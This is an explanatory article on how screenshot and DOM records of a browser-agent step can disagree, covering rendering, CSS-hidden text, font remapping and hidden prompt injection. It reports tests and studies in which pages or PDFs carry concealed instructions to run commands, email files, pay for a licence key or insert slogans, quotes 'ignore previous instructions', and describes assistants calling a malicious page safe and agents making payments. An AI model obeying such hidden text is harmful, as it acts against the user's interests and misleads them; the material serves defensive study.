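# Deciding which record to trust when the screenshot and the DOM record of an agent step disagree

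## How one agent step produces two records

A browser agent is an AI system that opens web pages, reads them, fills in forms and presses buttons for a user. A reviewer checking that work afterwards depends on what the agent's software saved at each step, which is often two files. The pixel record is a screenshot or video frame. The DOM record is a copy of the page's structured state at the same step, taken from the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's tree of a page's elements and text. It also includes styles and positions if the recorder kept them. The two files hold different kinds of information, so they always differ somehow, and many of the differences are harmless. A conflict is a difference that would change the reviewer's conclusion.

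In a constructed example, a user asks an agent for an order's total, and the agent opens the checkout page and answers $41. A reviewer later opens the two records of that step and finds a total of $85 in the screenshot but $41 in the DOM record.

The screenshot, the DOM record and the agent's answer are not enough to establish whether the agent made a mistake when it answered $41 and the screenshot showed $85. The agent may have received only text that its software took from the page. In that case it reported its input correctly, and the fault lies with the page or with whoever decided that text was enough. If the agent received only the screenshot, the $41 needs another explanation, such as a misreading or a figure left over from an earlier page, and the match with the DOM record may be a coincidence or a clue. The page might contain text that the screen hides, or use a font that draws one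 digit in the shape of another. The recorder might also have saved the two files a moment apart while the total was changing. Even $85 may not be the true price, because what the shop would charge depends on its server, which neither file captures.

### One step of an agent

Web agents vary considerably in design, but they share a loop. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes how software gathers content from the current page and sends it to a large language model along with the user's task. The model replies with an instruction, such as to click the button labelled "Continue". The software carries out the instruction, and the cycle repeats on the resulting page.

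The model has no direct access to the page. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a setup in which the developer's application receives the model's requests, performs them on the computer, captures the results and returns them. Google's *Computer use* describes a similar setup, in which the application sends the user's prompt and a screenshot to the model and gets back a suggested action. The agent input is the exact text and images sent to the model at a given step, after all filtering, labelling and resizing.

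Ishmam and Marino (2026) express the distinction in symbols in *TIMEWARP*, a benchmark that tests web agents on old and new designs of the same sites. The environment has an underlying state *s*, which the agent does not observe. An observation function O turns that state into an observation *o* = O(*s*), which may be HTML, a screenshot, a screenshot with marks drawn on it, or an accessibility tree (a simplified outline of the page). Two observation functions applied to the same *s* could yield $85 and $41 even if both work correctly.

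The action at step *t* depends on more than the current page. In the same notation, the agent works from a history of all observations up to *t* and all its own earlier responses. Ishmam and Marino note that many large observations can overflow or confuse the model, so builders approximate the history with the latest observation and the earlier responses. A price the agent noted three pages ago can therefore still be in its input after the page itself has been dropped. A reviewer who looks only at the two records of step *t* could fail to find where $41 came from.

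A single step can also contain several actions. Anthropic's current toolset lets the model request, for example, a click, some typing and a screenshot in one reply. Only screenshots and zooms must return images, while a click can return just the text "OK". So the screen may pass through several states that the model never receives, even if a recorder saves them all.

Agents observe a page in one of three main ways. Text-only agents read the DOM or something derived from it. Screenshot-only agents work from the image, sometimes using optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text from an image. Hybrid agents receive both kinds of input. Shapira and colleagues point out that an agent relying only on the DOM may misunderstand content that exists only visually, such as a loaded image or an advertisement.

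### From the DOM to the screen

A browser renders a page by turning the DOM, styles and fonts into pixels. The DOM record and the screenshot are copies taken at different points in that process.

MDN's *Document Object Model (DOM)* explains that the browser parses the HTML a server sends, builds the DOM tree in memory and uses it to display the page, and that scripts can then change the page's structure, style or content. The DOM can therefore differ greatly from the file the server sent. For example, a checkout page might arrive with an empty space for the total, which a script fills in once it has added the postage.

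Harrelson's *RenderingNG architecture* divides what Google's Chrome browser does next into twelve stages, a few of which matter for following a price to the screen. The browser first applies the page's CSS, the rules for its appearance, to compute properties such as colour and font for each element. This stage is called style. The layout stage then works out the size and position of every element, so the total now has a box near the bottom of the order summary. The paint stage, despite its name, produces a display list, which is a set of drawing instructions rather than pixels. The browser groups those instructions into layers, and the raster stage executes them to produce image tiles in the graphics processor's memory, where the digits of the total first exist as pixels.

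During compositing, the browser puts each tile in place and applies visual effects such as scrolling, clipping and opacity. It then merges the result with the output of any embedded frames and with its own address bar and tabs, and the graphics processor draws it all to the screen. Frames from other sites run in separate processes, so if the shop embeds another company's payment form, the browser combines the form with the page around it only at this stage.

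In Chrome, scrolling and many animations can skip layout and paint and go straight to the compositor, so the picture can change a great deal while the text in the DOM stays the same. According to Harrelson, Chrome also gains speed by showing previously rendered content while new content is still on its way. The DOM can then briefly hold a new total while the display still shows the old one.

### Where each record branches off

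A DOM record can come from quite early in this sequence. Chrome DevTools' *DOMSnapshot Domain*, part of Chrome's debugging interface, specifies a command that returns the full DOM tree, including embedded frames, and the boxes that layout assigned to elements and runs of text. The command also returns the contents of templates, which are page fragments that the browser does not display. It returns computed styles only if the recorder requests them by name. The order in which elements paint over each other is optional, as are the blended background colour and the final opacity of text, which are both off by default. A valid DOM record may therefore contain "$41" and a precise box for it without showing whether another element covered that box or whether the text was transparent.

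The text boxes in such a snapshot are in document coordinates, which ignore scrolling, so finding an element's position in the window requires subtracting the scroll offset, which is stored in a separate field. An element 1,900 pixels down the document, on a page scrolled by 1,400, is 500 pixels below the top of the window. If the page has not scrolled and the window is 768 pixels high, the same element is well below the viewport, the part of the page that fits in the window. This calculation isn't possible if the recorder saves only the HTML.

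The accessibility tree comes a little later in the sequence. It is a simplified tree of roles, names and states that the browser or operating system builds for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. Many agents read it too. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, the browser derives it from the DOM and gives each object a name, a description, a role (button, list, link) and a state, such as checked or unchecked. *The Accessibility Tree*, by Boxhall, Gash and Kearney, explains that it needs fewer nodes because much of the information in the DOM is useful only for visual presentation. In a small example from *Accessibility Overview*, published by Chromium, the open-source project underneath Chrome, a page asking the user's age has six nodes: the page, a label, a text field with the value 42, a group and two buttons. The saving can be large on commercial pages. *Building Browser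 Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes a form field for "Total Weight (kg)" that took over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of accessibility text. This saving is a large part of why agent builders like the format.

According to Chromium's *Blink Accessibility*, Chromium updates this tree after layout is complete, in parallel with the graphics work. (Servo, a separate browser engine, also updates its tree after layout.) The tree can therefore reflect styles and positions, but it takes no information from the finished picture. Chromium does not expose whitespace, plain wrapper elements, or elements that CSS hides with `display: none` or `visibility: hidden`.

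In general, the tree contains what is visible and omits what isn't, but this is not safe to rely on. A page's developer can mark any element with the attribute `aria-hidden`, which removes the element and everything inside it from the exposed tree but leaves them on the screen. Chromium also lets hidden elements contribute to the name of a visible control, so a button that shows "Pay $85" could in principle have the accessible name "Pay $41". Vardanyan warns that when a snapshot does not reflect which elements lie on top, an agent may click something in the background while a dialog is open.

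The screenshot comes from the end of the sequence, after drawing, and is the only one of the three records that shows the combined effect of fonts, overlaps, images and transparency. It contains only pixels, with no elements or link addresses, and a person or a model has to read any text from the image. It also omits whatever was below the edge of the window or underneath a dialog. Screenshots vary in scope. Anthropic's computer tool captures the full display, including browser controls, whereas a browser automation library can capture the page alone.

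There is little choice but to rely on the screenshot when a site draws most of its content on a canvas, a page element on which a program paints pixels directly without creating text elements. Vardanyan names Google Sheets, Figma and Canva as applications that run mainly on a canvas. The DOM and the accessibility interfaces do not expose the individual objects inside it. If the checkout page drew its order summary on a canvas, the DOM record would contain the canvas element but not the price.

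Neither file is the agent input, even when it looks like it. Anthropic's toolset rejects images above a size limit, so the developer's application has to shrink a large screenshot before sending it. The sample code that Anthropic supplies multiplies each side by

min(1, 1568 / longest side, √(1,150,000 / total pixels)).

A display of 1512 by 982 pixels is scaled down to 1330 by 864. A display of 3840 by 2160 is scaled down to about 1430 by 804, which shrinks a digit 20 pixels tall to between 7 and 8 pixels. The pixel limit depends on the model; Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* gives a limit of 3.75 million pixels for Claude Opus 4.7. The model can use the toolset's zoom action to request one region at full resolution. If the recorder saved the original image and the model received the small one without zooming, the reviewer sees a sharper picture than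 the agent did.

Text is narrowed in a similar way. In one example in OpenAI's developer guide, an agent fills in a form for a visitor badge. When it reads the page, the program that connects it to the browser returns the text of the page body and the developer's hand-typed list of two controls. The model gets no image and no DOM tree with styles and positions. A complete DOM record of that step would hold far more than the model received.

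### Four questions

For a reviewer, "what was on the page?" combines four questions, and each needs its own evidence.

1. What did the page store? This concerns the text and elements in the DOM at that moment, whether or not anyone could see them. A DOM record is the natural evidence, as far as the recorder's settings allowed.
2. What did the display show? This concerns the pixels after drawing. A screenshot is direct evidence for the area it covers at the instant of capture, and for nothing outside that.
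3. What did the agent receive? Only the agent input answers this. A saved screenshot or DOM record can stand in for it if there is reason to think that the software sent the same thing to the model, which is something to check and not to assume.
4. What would a person have noticed? A figure can be on the screen in pale grey type at the edge of the window and escape most people. No file answers this one by itself; it takes a judgment about human attention, with the screenshot as a starting point.

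The two records can disagree even on an honest page. Suppose a shop adds a $9 delivery surcharge and prints it in small type beneath the payment button, just below the bottom of the window. An agent that reads the text of the whole page receives the surcharge, but one that works from a screenshot of the viewport doesn't unless it scrolls. A person could scroll down and find it, or could pay without looking. Whether someone concludes that the surcharge "was on the page" depends on whether they check the DOM record or the screenshot.

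In the checkout case, the reviewer has evidence that the page stored $41 and the display showed $85. The case as described has no evidence of what input the agent received, so the reviewer can't tell whether the agent misread it. The user could still have reason to complain even if the agent copied its input perfectly, because the answer was misleading to a user who would have seen $85 on the screen.

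## Text the page holds but the screen hides or moves

In the checkout example, the page may hold both prices but display only the $85 total with postage, keeping the $41 price of the goods in a folded breakdown. An agent that reads the page as text would then receive both prices, quite possibly with $41 first. CSS can keep stored text off the screen in many ways, and the method affects which copies of the page include the text. A reviewer who can tell which method a page used can often work out which kinds of agent would have received the text.

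### How text stays off the screen

The most thorough way to hide text is `display: none`. The browser builds no layout box for the element or anything inside it, and lays out the rest of the page as if the element weren't there. Almost every page has parts that start out this way. The WHATWG HTML Standard's suggested default styles apply `display: none` to the page title, scripts, style sheets and any dialog or pop-up panel that is not open.

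An element with `visibility: hidden` keeps its space on the page, but the browser doesn't paint it. An element inside it can turn visibility back on, so a hidden paragraph can contain one visible word. An element with `opacity: 0` is fully transparent but also keeps its space, and a button in this state still receives clicks.

The other methods use properties that have everyday purposes. An author can give text the same colour as its background or make it one pixel tall. Clipping limits the area in which the browser paints an element and hides any text outside it. An author can also position text beyond the edge of the page. *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree*, from the web standards consortium W3C, has a heading at `top: -9999em`. At an ordinary text size, that is about 160,000 pixels above the page, where scrolling can't reach it. An opaque element, such as a cookie banner,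 can also cover the text.

### What each copy keeps

The table shows what happens to one paragraph in four copies of a page. Raw DOM text is the contents of every text node, which a script reads with `textContent`. `innerText` is a browser property that returns text as rendered, and here the script reads it from the whole page at once.

| Method | Raw DOM text | `innerText` | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
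|---|---|---|---|---|
| `display: none` | Yes | No | No, but it can name another element | No |
| `visibility: hidden` | Yes | No | No, but it can name another element | No, only a blank space |
| `opacity: 0` | Yes | Yes | Yes, possibly marked invisible | No |
| Text in the background colour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One-pixel text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Specks at most |
| Clipped away | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
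| Positioned off the page | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Behind an opaque element | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The `innerText` column follows from the algorithm in WHATWG's *Semantics, structure, and APIs of HTML documents*. It goes through the page's contents in stored order and drops text that has no layout box or whose visibility is not `visible`. It does not check opacity, colour, size, clipping, position or overlap, so for six of the eight methods, an agent that reads `innerText` receives words that a person looking at the screen would not see.

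If a script reads the `innerText` of a `display: none` element directly, it gets all of the element's text, but reading the parent's `innerText` leaves that text out. A recorder that reads elements one by one can therefore save text that a single read of the whole page would omit. By contrast, the browser tests in Cobalt's *getter tests* expect an empty string when a script reads a `visibility: hidden` element directly.

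zalan (2022) reported that WebKit, the engine in Safari, incorrectly implemented the HTML standard's definition of "being rendered" (*HTMLElement.innerText should return the content of a clipped box*). An innerText capture from a browser with that fault could lack clipped text that the standard would include.

MDN's *ARIA* confirms the first two rows of the accessibility column. *Hiding and updating content*, by Boxhall, Gash and Kearney, gives the rule behind the others. Text that doesn't show on the screen stays in the accessibility tree unless someone has explicitly hidden it. A page's author can still remove any of it with `aria-hidden`.

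A W3C example confirms that hidden text can still name a visible element, as with the "Pay $85" button. The table cell for zero opacity is less certain. Chromium's *Offscreen, Invisible and Size* classifies both transparent elements and those that use `display: none` as invisible. So whether an agent receives transparent text can depend on whether its builder filters on that label.

### Several meanings of "visible"

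What it means for a log to record an element as visible depends on the test used. In WHATWG's HTML Standard, "visible" doesn't even imply a visual medium. Suppose a fully transparent button labelled "Confirm order" is of normal size and in the middle of the window, with nothing in front of it. `innerText` still returns the label, because the button has a box and its visibility is `visible`.

Browsers also have a method for checking visibility, `checkVisibility()`, which the CSS Working Group's *CSSOM View Module Level 1* specifies. With no options, it returns true for the transparent button. It returns false if the element has no box, or if an ancestor's styles make the browser skip its contents. If the caller turns on the opacity check, it also returns false when the button or any ancestor has an opacity of exactly 0. Tab Atkins, who takes part in the working group, explained that having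 no box is the most common kind of invisibility. The browser can't reliably infer whether a caller also cares about opacity.

Even the stricter setting passes a button at 1% opacity, as well as one that a graphics filter makes completely transparent. The CSS Working Group discussed testing for `filter: opacity(0)` but decided not to add the test.

Playwright, a browser automation library, counts an element as visible when it has a non-empty bounding box and does not have `visibility: hidden`. Its documentation states that elements with zero opacity count as visible. The rule in Puppeteer's *ElementHandle.isVisible() method* is nearly the same. This suits a tool that needs to know whether it can operate a control, since a transparent button can take a click. But Playwright would also count an element of zero width and height as not visible, even though, as Atkins points out, it can still show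 an outline or a shadow. According to Cypress' *Interacting with Elements*, version 16 of that testing tool relies on `checkVisibility()` and treats zero opacity as hidden when a test asserts that something is visible. Two correctly working test suites can therefore report opposite results for the "Confirm order" button.

Intersection Observer version 2, a browser feature that notifies a script when an element comes into view, applies a much stricter test. According to web.dev's *Trust is good, observation is best*, an element fails if it or any element containing it has an opacity below 1, or if other content might be covering it. It also fails if a filter applies to it, or if the page has transformed it in any way other than moving it or enlarging it proportionally. This test rules out the transparent button, but also a button at 90% opacity that anyone could read. MDN's *IntersectionObserver*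 calls the algorithm conservative for this reason. Web Platform DX's *Intersection observer visibility tracking* lists the feature as supported in Chrome and Edge but not in Firefox or Safari.

Even this test can pass an element that misleads people. A browser test on Searchfox, which hosts Firefox's source code, requires that a fully transparent element in front of another not count as covering it. If the page lays the transparent "Confirm order" button over an ordinary "Cancel" button, "Cancel" counts as visible by the strictest of these tests. The screenshot shows an agent clicking "Cancel", but the shop receives an order. The screenshot is accurate but gives the wrong idea of what the click did. The DOM record could correct this if the recorder saved stacking order and opacity.

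W3C's definition of visible content is the closest to what a reviewer usually means. Content is visible if making it fully transparent would change the pixels of any part of the document that is in the viewport or can be scrolled into it. By this definition, the transparent button, white text on a white background, and text behind an opaque banner are not visible, but a paragraph further down the page is. Applying the definition requires comparing two renderings, and a saved DOM record and screenshot provide only one.

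### Text that moves

Text can also reach the screen intact but in a different order. CSS lets an author lay out a row of items in reverse without changing the DOM, as in this constructed line from a delivery page:

```
<p style="display: flex; flex-direction: row-reverse;
          justify-content: flex-end; gap: 0.3em">
  <span>Standard</span>
  <span>is cheaper than</span>
  <span>Express</span>
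</p>
```

The screen shows "Express is cheaper than Standard", but the stored text is "Standard is cheaper than Express". `innerText` returns the three pieces ("Standard", "is cheaper than" and "Express") in stored order, each on its own line, because WHATWG's algorithm collects text in content order. The accessibility tree normally keeps the stored order too. If a user asks for the cheaper delivery, an agent that reads the text will choose Standard and one that reads the screenshot will choose Express, though both read their input correctly. Both records contain the same words, so a reviewer who checks only which words appear will miss the difference. The reviewer can detect it from the horizontal positions of the three pieces, if the recorder kept them.

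Absolute positioning has the same effect over longer distances, since it lets an author place an element anywhere regardless of its position in the DOM. For example, two prices stored beside their own products in the DOM can appear beside each other's products on the screen.

Rotation is harder to find from positions alone. Rotating the number 61 by a half turn makes it look much like 19 but leaves the rectangle around it unchanged. Scaling can also mislead, because the property `clientWidth` ignores transforms, according to the CSS Working Group's specification. If a page shrinks a 600-pixel-wide paragraph to a hundredth of its size, the paragraph is 6 pixels wide on the screen, but a recorder that saves `clientWidth` stores 600.

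Writing direction can reverse the order in which characters appear on screen. HTML's `bdo` element overrides direction, so if a page stores `58$` inside a `bdo` element set to run right to left, the screen shows $85. Invisible control characters in the text can do the same, but some saved copies may not include them. In *innerText doesn't return some characters which textContent does return*, nipp2222 reported that Firefox's `innerText` drops several characters of this kind. Mozilla's tracker lists the report as unconfirmed. If the report is right, a recorder using `innerText` could save the text without the character that explains its order on screen.

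This can also happen when nobody intends to deceive. WHATWG gives the example of a chat about Arabic, where an English speaker's message begins with an Arabic phrase and ends with "right?". The browser infers the direction from the first letter, treats the whole message as right-to-left text, and puts "right?" to the left of the Arabic.

### Ordinary reasons to hide text

Most hidden text has an innocent purpose. A button that shows only a magnifying glass needs a word such as "Search" for people who use screen readers, and developers commonly place that word off-screen or clip it. Many pages begin with a "Skip to content" link that lets keyboard users bypass the menu and typically stays hidden until they reach it. Closed menus, dialogs and question-and-answer panels keep their text in the DOM until a visitor opens them. The CSS Working Group also defined a property, `content-visibility`,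 that can speed up pages by letting the browser skip layout and painting for content that isn't needed yet.

WHATWG tells authors to hide content with the `hidden` attribute rather than an inline style, so some of these pages break the rules of HTML. That suggests carelessness or an old template much more than deceit.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, measured how common hidden text is on GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code, and how often it is directed at AI systems. They searched 142.7 million issues, comments and proposed code changes for HTML comments, which are in the raw text but not displayed by GitHub. After they removed routine markers left by software, 4.9 million items (3.4%) still had hidden text, mostly notes to human editors, disabled passages and other tool markers. They confirmed that 2,281 items, about one in 2,150 of those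 with hidden text, contained text directed at AI systems, and that only 43 of these were attacks on someone else's AI agent.

The person who posts hidden instructions may not have written them or know they are there. Nakibly and Babo found that, without a further check, 60% of the findings their classifier had confirmed would have been attributed to the wrong person, because the text came from a template that the project supplied and the poster had only filled in.

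How text is hidden is weak evidence of intent, because the same CSS can hide a "Search" label or a request to email someone's files. The wording is better evidence, particularly if the hidden text is addressed to an AI system or contradicts the figure on the screen.

### Two small tests from 2026

In September 2026 Adrian Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections and asked the AI system he runs at home about it (*Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton 2026). The page gave the price of an annual subscription as £52 and contained six instructions to AI readers. One was in a visible note. The other five were hidden in an HTML comment, a `display: none` block, white text on white, the alternative text of an image, and a one-pixel element marked as hidden from screen readers. Among other things, the instructions were to run a command, email configuration files to an outside address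 and tell the user that the subscription was free.

Four of the six, the visible note and three of the five hidden instructions, reached the model as ordinary page text. The software that fetched the page kept every text node and applied no CSS, so it kept the `display: none` block, the white text and the one-pixel element. It dropped the comment and the alternative text because neither is a text node.

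Going by the standards, an agent that received the full HTML would have had all six. With `innerText` it would have had three, because `innerText` also omits the `display: none` block. An agent that read the accessibility tree should also have received three, but not the same three, because the tree includes the image's alternative text and omits the one-pixel element. The screenshot contained only the visible note.

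Saxton put his question through three routes, including a research agent that could write files, run commands and send email. All three gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. He checked afterwards and found no new files, tasks, emails or agents. But he tested only one page on one system, both of which he wrote, and the instructions were easy to recognise as suspicious. He doesn't rely on the result, and uses a program outside the model to stop an agent that has read a page from running commands or writing or sending anything.

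James Howard's test used less suspicious material. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes two PDF versions of a school algebra quiz that looked the same when printed, with five numbered problems and an optional challenge. One had extra material in its text layer, the machine-readable text that software extracts from a PDF, including a sixth problem, to solve *t*² − 11*t* + 24 = 0, and requests that the solver identify itself and produce a cryptographic signature.

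Howard gave each version of the quiz to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and asked for a complete answer sheet. Neither added a sixth problem to the ordinary quiz. On the altered quiz, both solved the sixth problem correctly (*t* = 3 or *t* = 8) and noted that it was in the text layer but not on the visible page. Neither identified itself or complied with the request for a signature.

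The assistants appear to have resisted hidden text that looked like a command but accepted text that looked like homework. It's debatable whether accepting the latter was a mistake, because the user had asked for a complete answer sheet and both assistants disclosed where the problem came from. Without that disclosure, a reviewer with only the printed page would probably have concluded that the assistants invented the problem.

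Howard had also stored two of the visible questions in swapped order, and both assistants answered them in the printed order. They may have looked at an image of the page or followed the question numbers, but he couldn't observe how either one processed the file. He also ran each assistant only once per version, so the experiment produced only four answer sheets about a PDF and can't show how often web agents would do the same.

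### How common hidden text for AI systems is

The largest count from the open web is in Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction to an AI system inside material that the system reads while doing something else. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and validated the matches by hand and in groups. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages at 285 hosts. That is about 8 pages in a million. (Nakibly and Babo cite a rate of roughly 13 per million pages from the same work, but that appears to come from dividing all 15,387 injections by the 1.2 billion addresses, although some of those injections came from two other search services.)

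About half of the 15,387 injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends alongside a page, so neither a DOM record nor a screenshot would contain them. Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. The researchers reloaded these pages in January 2026 to check which injections a person could see, but many had gone by then. Of the 2,939 they could still examine, they classed 236 as visible and 2,703 as non-visible.

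However, their definition of non-visible includes text outside the part of the page first in view, which a person could scroll to, and text whose contrast with its background is below 4.5 to 1. Mid-grey type on white can fall just short of that ratio and still be readable. These two categories were among the largest, with 1,802 and 2,397 cases, and an injection could fall into more than one category. The number of injections that no one could have seen is therefore below 2,703 out of 2,939, but it can't be calculated from the published totals. Only 281 cases used `display: none` or `visibility: hidden`, which `innerText` filters out, so an agent that relied on `innerText` would have received most of the concealed instructions.

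Many of the injections had aims other than theft. The most common template told the reader to return random numbers, apparently to spoil the data that automated tools collect. Thousands of others asked AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, or tried to make them reveal that they were machines.

Khodayari and colleagues also had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of these injections. The models followed the hidden instruction in 3.9% of trials when they received plain text, and in 1.1% when they received HTML. Converting a page to plain text removes the tags and styles that mark a passage as hidden. The HTML figure makes the models look slightly more resistant than they are, since about a fifth of those trials ended in errors, mostly because the page was too long.

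The count is a lower bound. It depends on known phrases, so it misses unusual wording and most other languages, and it can't find instructions inside images or ones that a site serves only to AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on two live criminal campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. Both placed text off-screen with CSS or put it in metadata. One site posed as documentation for a programming library and told AI agents to buy a $3 licence key. When Zscaler tested its own agent with 26 models, four made the payment.

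The limited evidence on trends suggests an increase. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections on the web in February 2026 than in November 2025. Nakibly and Babo found that hidden texts directed at AI rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and proposed code changes on GitHub over four months of 2026. The fastest-growing use there was projects leaving hidden notes for their own agents.

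## Text the screen shows but the page stores differently or not at all

The $85 in the checkout screenshot may not exist as text anywhere in the page. The page might store "$41" and use a font that draws those digits as 8 and 5, or a program might have painted the total on a canvas and left an outdated "$41" in the DOM. A tool can handle hidden text by filtering out whatever the screen doesn't show, but filtering can't recover a figure that the page's text never contained.

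### How a font turns characters into shapes

A page stores text as code points, the numbers that identify characters. The dollar sign is 36, the digit 4 is 52 and the digit 1 is 49. The font file contains the characters' shapes, called glyphs, and numbers them separately. A table in the font, the character map, matches code points to glyphs.

Microsoft describes the lookup in its specification of OpenType, a widely used font format. The standard table for basic characters divides code points into ranges of consecutive numbers. Software finds the range that contains the stored code point and, in the simplest case, adds that range's offset to get a glyph number. In the specification's example, codes 30 to 90 have an offset of −18, so code 52, the digit 4, maps to glyph 34. The browser draws whatever outline the font has for glyph 34. If no range contains the code, the lookup gives glyph 0,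 the missing-character glyph, which often looks like an empty box.

Nothing in this process checks that the outline resembles the character. Such a check would be hard to write, because fonts legitimately draw the same letter in very different ways, and some contain only ornaments. For symbols that the Unicode standard lacks, Microsoft tells font makers to use private-use code points, which have no fixed meaning. Many sites have drawn their icons this way, so the screen may show a shopping cart while the DOM contains a character that means nothing outside that font.

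A font can draw a 4 as an 8 because its map links the code for 4 to the glyph for 8. It can also do this with a normal map if the outline stored for 4 is shaped like an 8. Both look the same on screen, and someone who inspects only the map will miss the altered outline. Fonts can also swap glyphs after the lookup, as many do to join "f" and "i" into one shape.

### The checkout total in a remapped font

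Suppose the checkout page stores `$41`, but its font draws 4 as 8 and 1 as 5, so the screen shows $85. The table compares this page with one that also shows $85 but stores a dollar sign and two private-use characters, which its font draws as 8 and 5.

| What someone checks | 4 drawn as 8, 1 drawn as 5 | Private-use characters drawn as 8 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DOM record | $41 | $ and two characters with no standard meaning |
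| Accessibility tree | $41 | The same as the DOM record |
| Screen reader | "Forty-one dollars" | Probably nothing useful after the dollar sign |
| Text copied and pasted into another program | $41 | $ and two boxes or blanks |
| OCR on the screenshot | $85 | $85 |

The browser builds the accessibility tree without using the rendered image, so a blind customer hears a total of $41 where a sighted customer reads $85. Copying the total keeps the code points but usually loses the font, so the pasted text usually shows $41. Find-in-page also searches the stored characters, so a search for 41 on the live page would highlight text that looks like 85.

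The swapped digits are harder to catch than the private-use characters because $41 is a plausible price. A reviewer can check other figures in the same font, since the swap normally affects every 4 and every 1. A stored date of 14 December, for example, would appear on screen as 58 December. Adding up the bill is a less reliable check. If the page stores $20 for goods and $21 for postage, the screen shows $20, $25 and a total of $85, which is wrong. But if it stores $30 and $11, the screen shows $30, $55 and $85, and the total is correct.

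The DOM record alone may not confirm the cause. It can include the font's name and address, but the mapping is in the font file, which a page can load from another server. If nobody saved that file, someone who opens the saved page later may get a substitute font and see $41. The original screenshot would then look wrong, although it correctly shows what was on the screen.

### Digits obscured to deter scraping

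Some sites use special fonts to stop programs from collecting their figures in bulk. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a web agent that encountered such fonts on live sites and placed second in the WebRetriever Challenge 2026, where agents had to find verifiable answers by operating real sites. On some sites, the DOM held rarely used code points that only the site's own font displayed as digits.

WebFovea works from screenshots, so it could still read the digits. It had trouble checking a figure against the page's text, because the tool it used for this replaces each obscured character with a question mark. According to Han, discarding every passage that contains such characters would not have worked. On one site, only 3.5% of a line was obscured, but that part was the value the task needed.

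Two digits make up 3.5% of a 57-character line, so a program that compares the whole line with the screenshot would find a match of more than 96%. A person skimming both would see the same label, year and unit. The amount of text that differs is therefore a poor guide to whether the difference matters. Han doesn't count the sites that obscure digits, so we can't tell from this example how common the practice is.

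When a site obscures digits to deter scraping, the screenshot shows the figure the site intends people to read. A scrambled or false figure in the DOM comes from the protection, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the site's published figure.

*ExpShield* (2024), a study of ways to protect web text from crawlers, lists similar techniques that need no special font. A site can replace Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look almost identical, so the screen shows "Total" but a search for the word finds nothing. It can also write characters as HTML entities, such as `&#52;` for 4. That may confuse a program that reads the raw HTML, but the browser decodes entities when it builds the DOM, so a DOM record would contain an ordinary 4.

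### A page that eleven assistants judged safe

In December 2025 the security company LayerX used a custom font to test whether AI assistants could judge the safety of a page they hadn't rendered. Most of the page's stored text was harmless fan fiction about a video game, but one passage looked like random characters. On the screen the fan fiction was invisible and the random-looking passage appeared as readable instructions. Anyone who followed them would have given an attacker remote control of their computer.

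LayerX asked eleven assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, whether the page was safe. All eleven said it posed no security concern, and in many cases they encouraged the user to follow the steps. Questions designed to help them notice the problem made no difference.

The test used one page and covered only assistants that fetch and parse HTML without fully rendering it, so it doesn't support LayerX's claim that the technique compromises "every AI system in the market". An agent working from a screenshot would have received the instructions as plain English, though it might still have misjudged the page as safe.

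The eleven assistants received the unreadable passage, which was a clue, but according to LayerX they treated it as noise. A reviewer can find the same clue without the font file if the DOM record includes styles. The styles would show that the page hides its readable text and displays gibberish at normal size, which needs an explanation.

Most of the vendors rejected LayerX's report. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the makers of Dia, an AI browser, closed it within two days as out of scope for their reporting programmes. Perplexity called the problem a known limitation of language models that process outside content rather than a flaw in its security controls. Google first gave the report high priority, then closed it in January 2026 because the scenario relied too heavily on social engineering, or tricking a person into doing the harmful thing themselves. Microsoft accepted the report, and LayerX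 considers it the only vendor to have fully addressed the issue.

The user asked about the page on their screen, but the assistants judged different text. The vendors have a reasonable point about scope, since the harm depends on a person typing in a command, but that doesn't affect whether the assistants' answers were correct. LayerX recommends that assistants compare the stored text with the rendered page, and that those unable to do so avoid strong claims such as "The page is safe."

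Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) advises people who ask an assistant about a command to copy and paste the exact command they plan to run. On a page like this one, they would copy the stored gibberish instead of the visible command. The assistant couldn't assess the gibberish, but the user should see from the mismatch that something is wrong.

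### Ordinary words on the screen, instructions in the text

Conversely, a font can make the screen show harmless text while the stored characters spell out an instruction to an AI system. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, Findings of EMNLP, 2025) reports two experiments with documents of this kind.

In the first experiment, web pages and PDFs contained disguised prompts meant to make a model insert a corporate slogan or a political view into its answer. The researchers tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4.1. Newer models have since replaced all six. With web pages, the slogan prompts succeeded in 46.67% of tests and the political prompts in 20%. With PDFs, the rates were 70% and 63.33%.

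Xiong and colleagues suggest that HTML markup interferes with the hidden prompt, but they did not test this. The percentages look like fractions of 30. If each comes from 30 tests, chance could explain the gap between web pages and PDFs for the slogans, but not for the political prompts.

Position and repetition also seemed to matter. Slogan prompts succeeded 40% of the time at the top of a document, 30% in the middle and 20% at the bottom. Success rose from 10% with one copy of the prompt to as much as 50% with many. GPT-4.1 was the most vulnerable model, at 76.67% for slogans and 80% for political prompts. The researchers take this as a sign that more capable models may be easier to attack, but the older models at the bottom of their comparison came from a different company, so differences in training could equally explain the gap.

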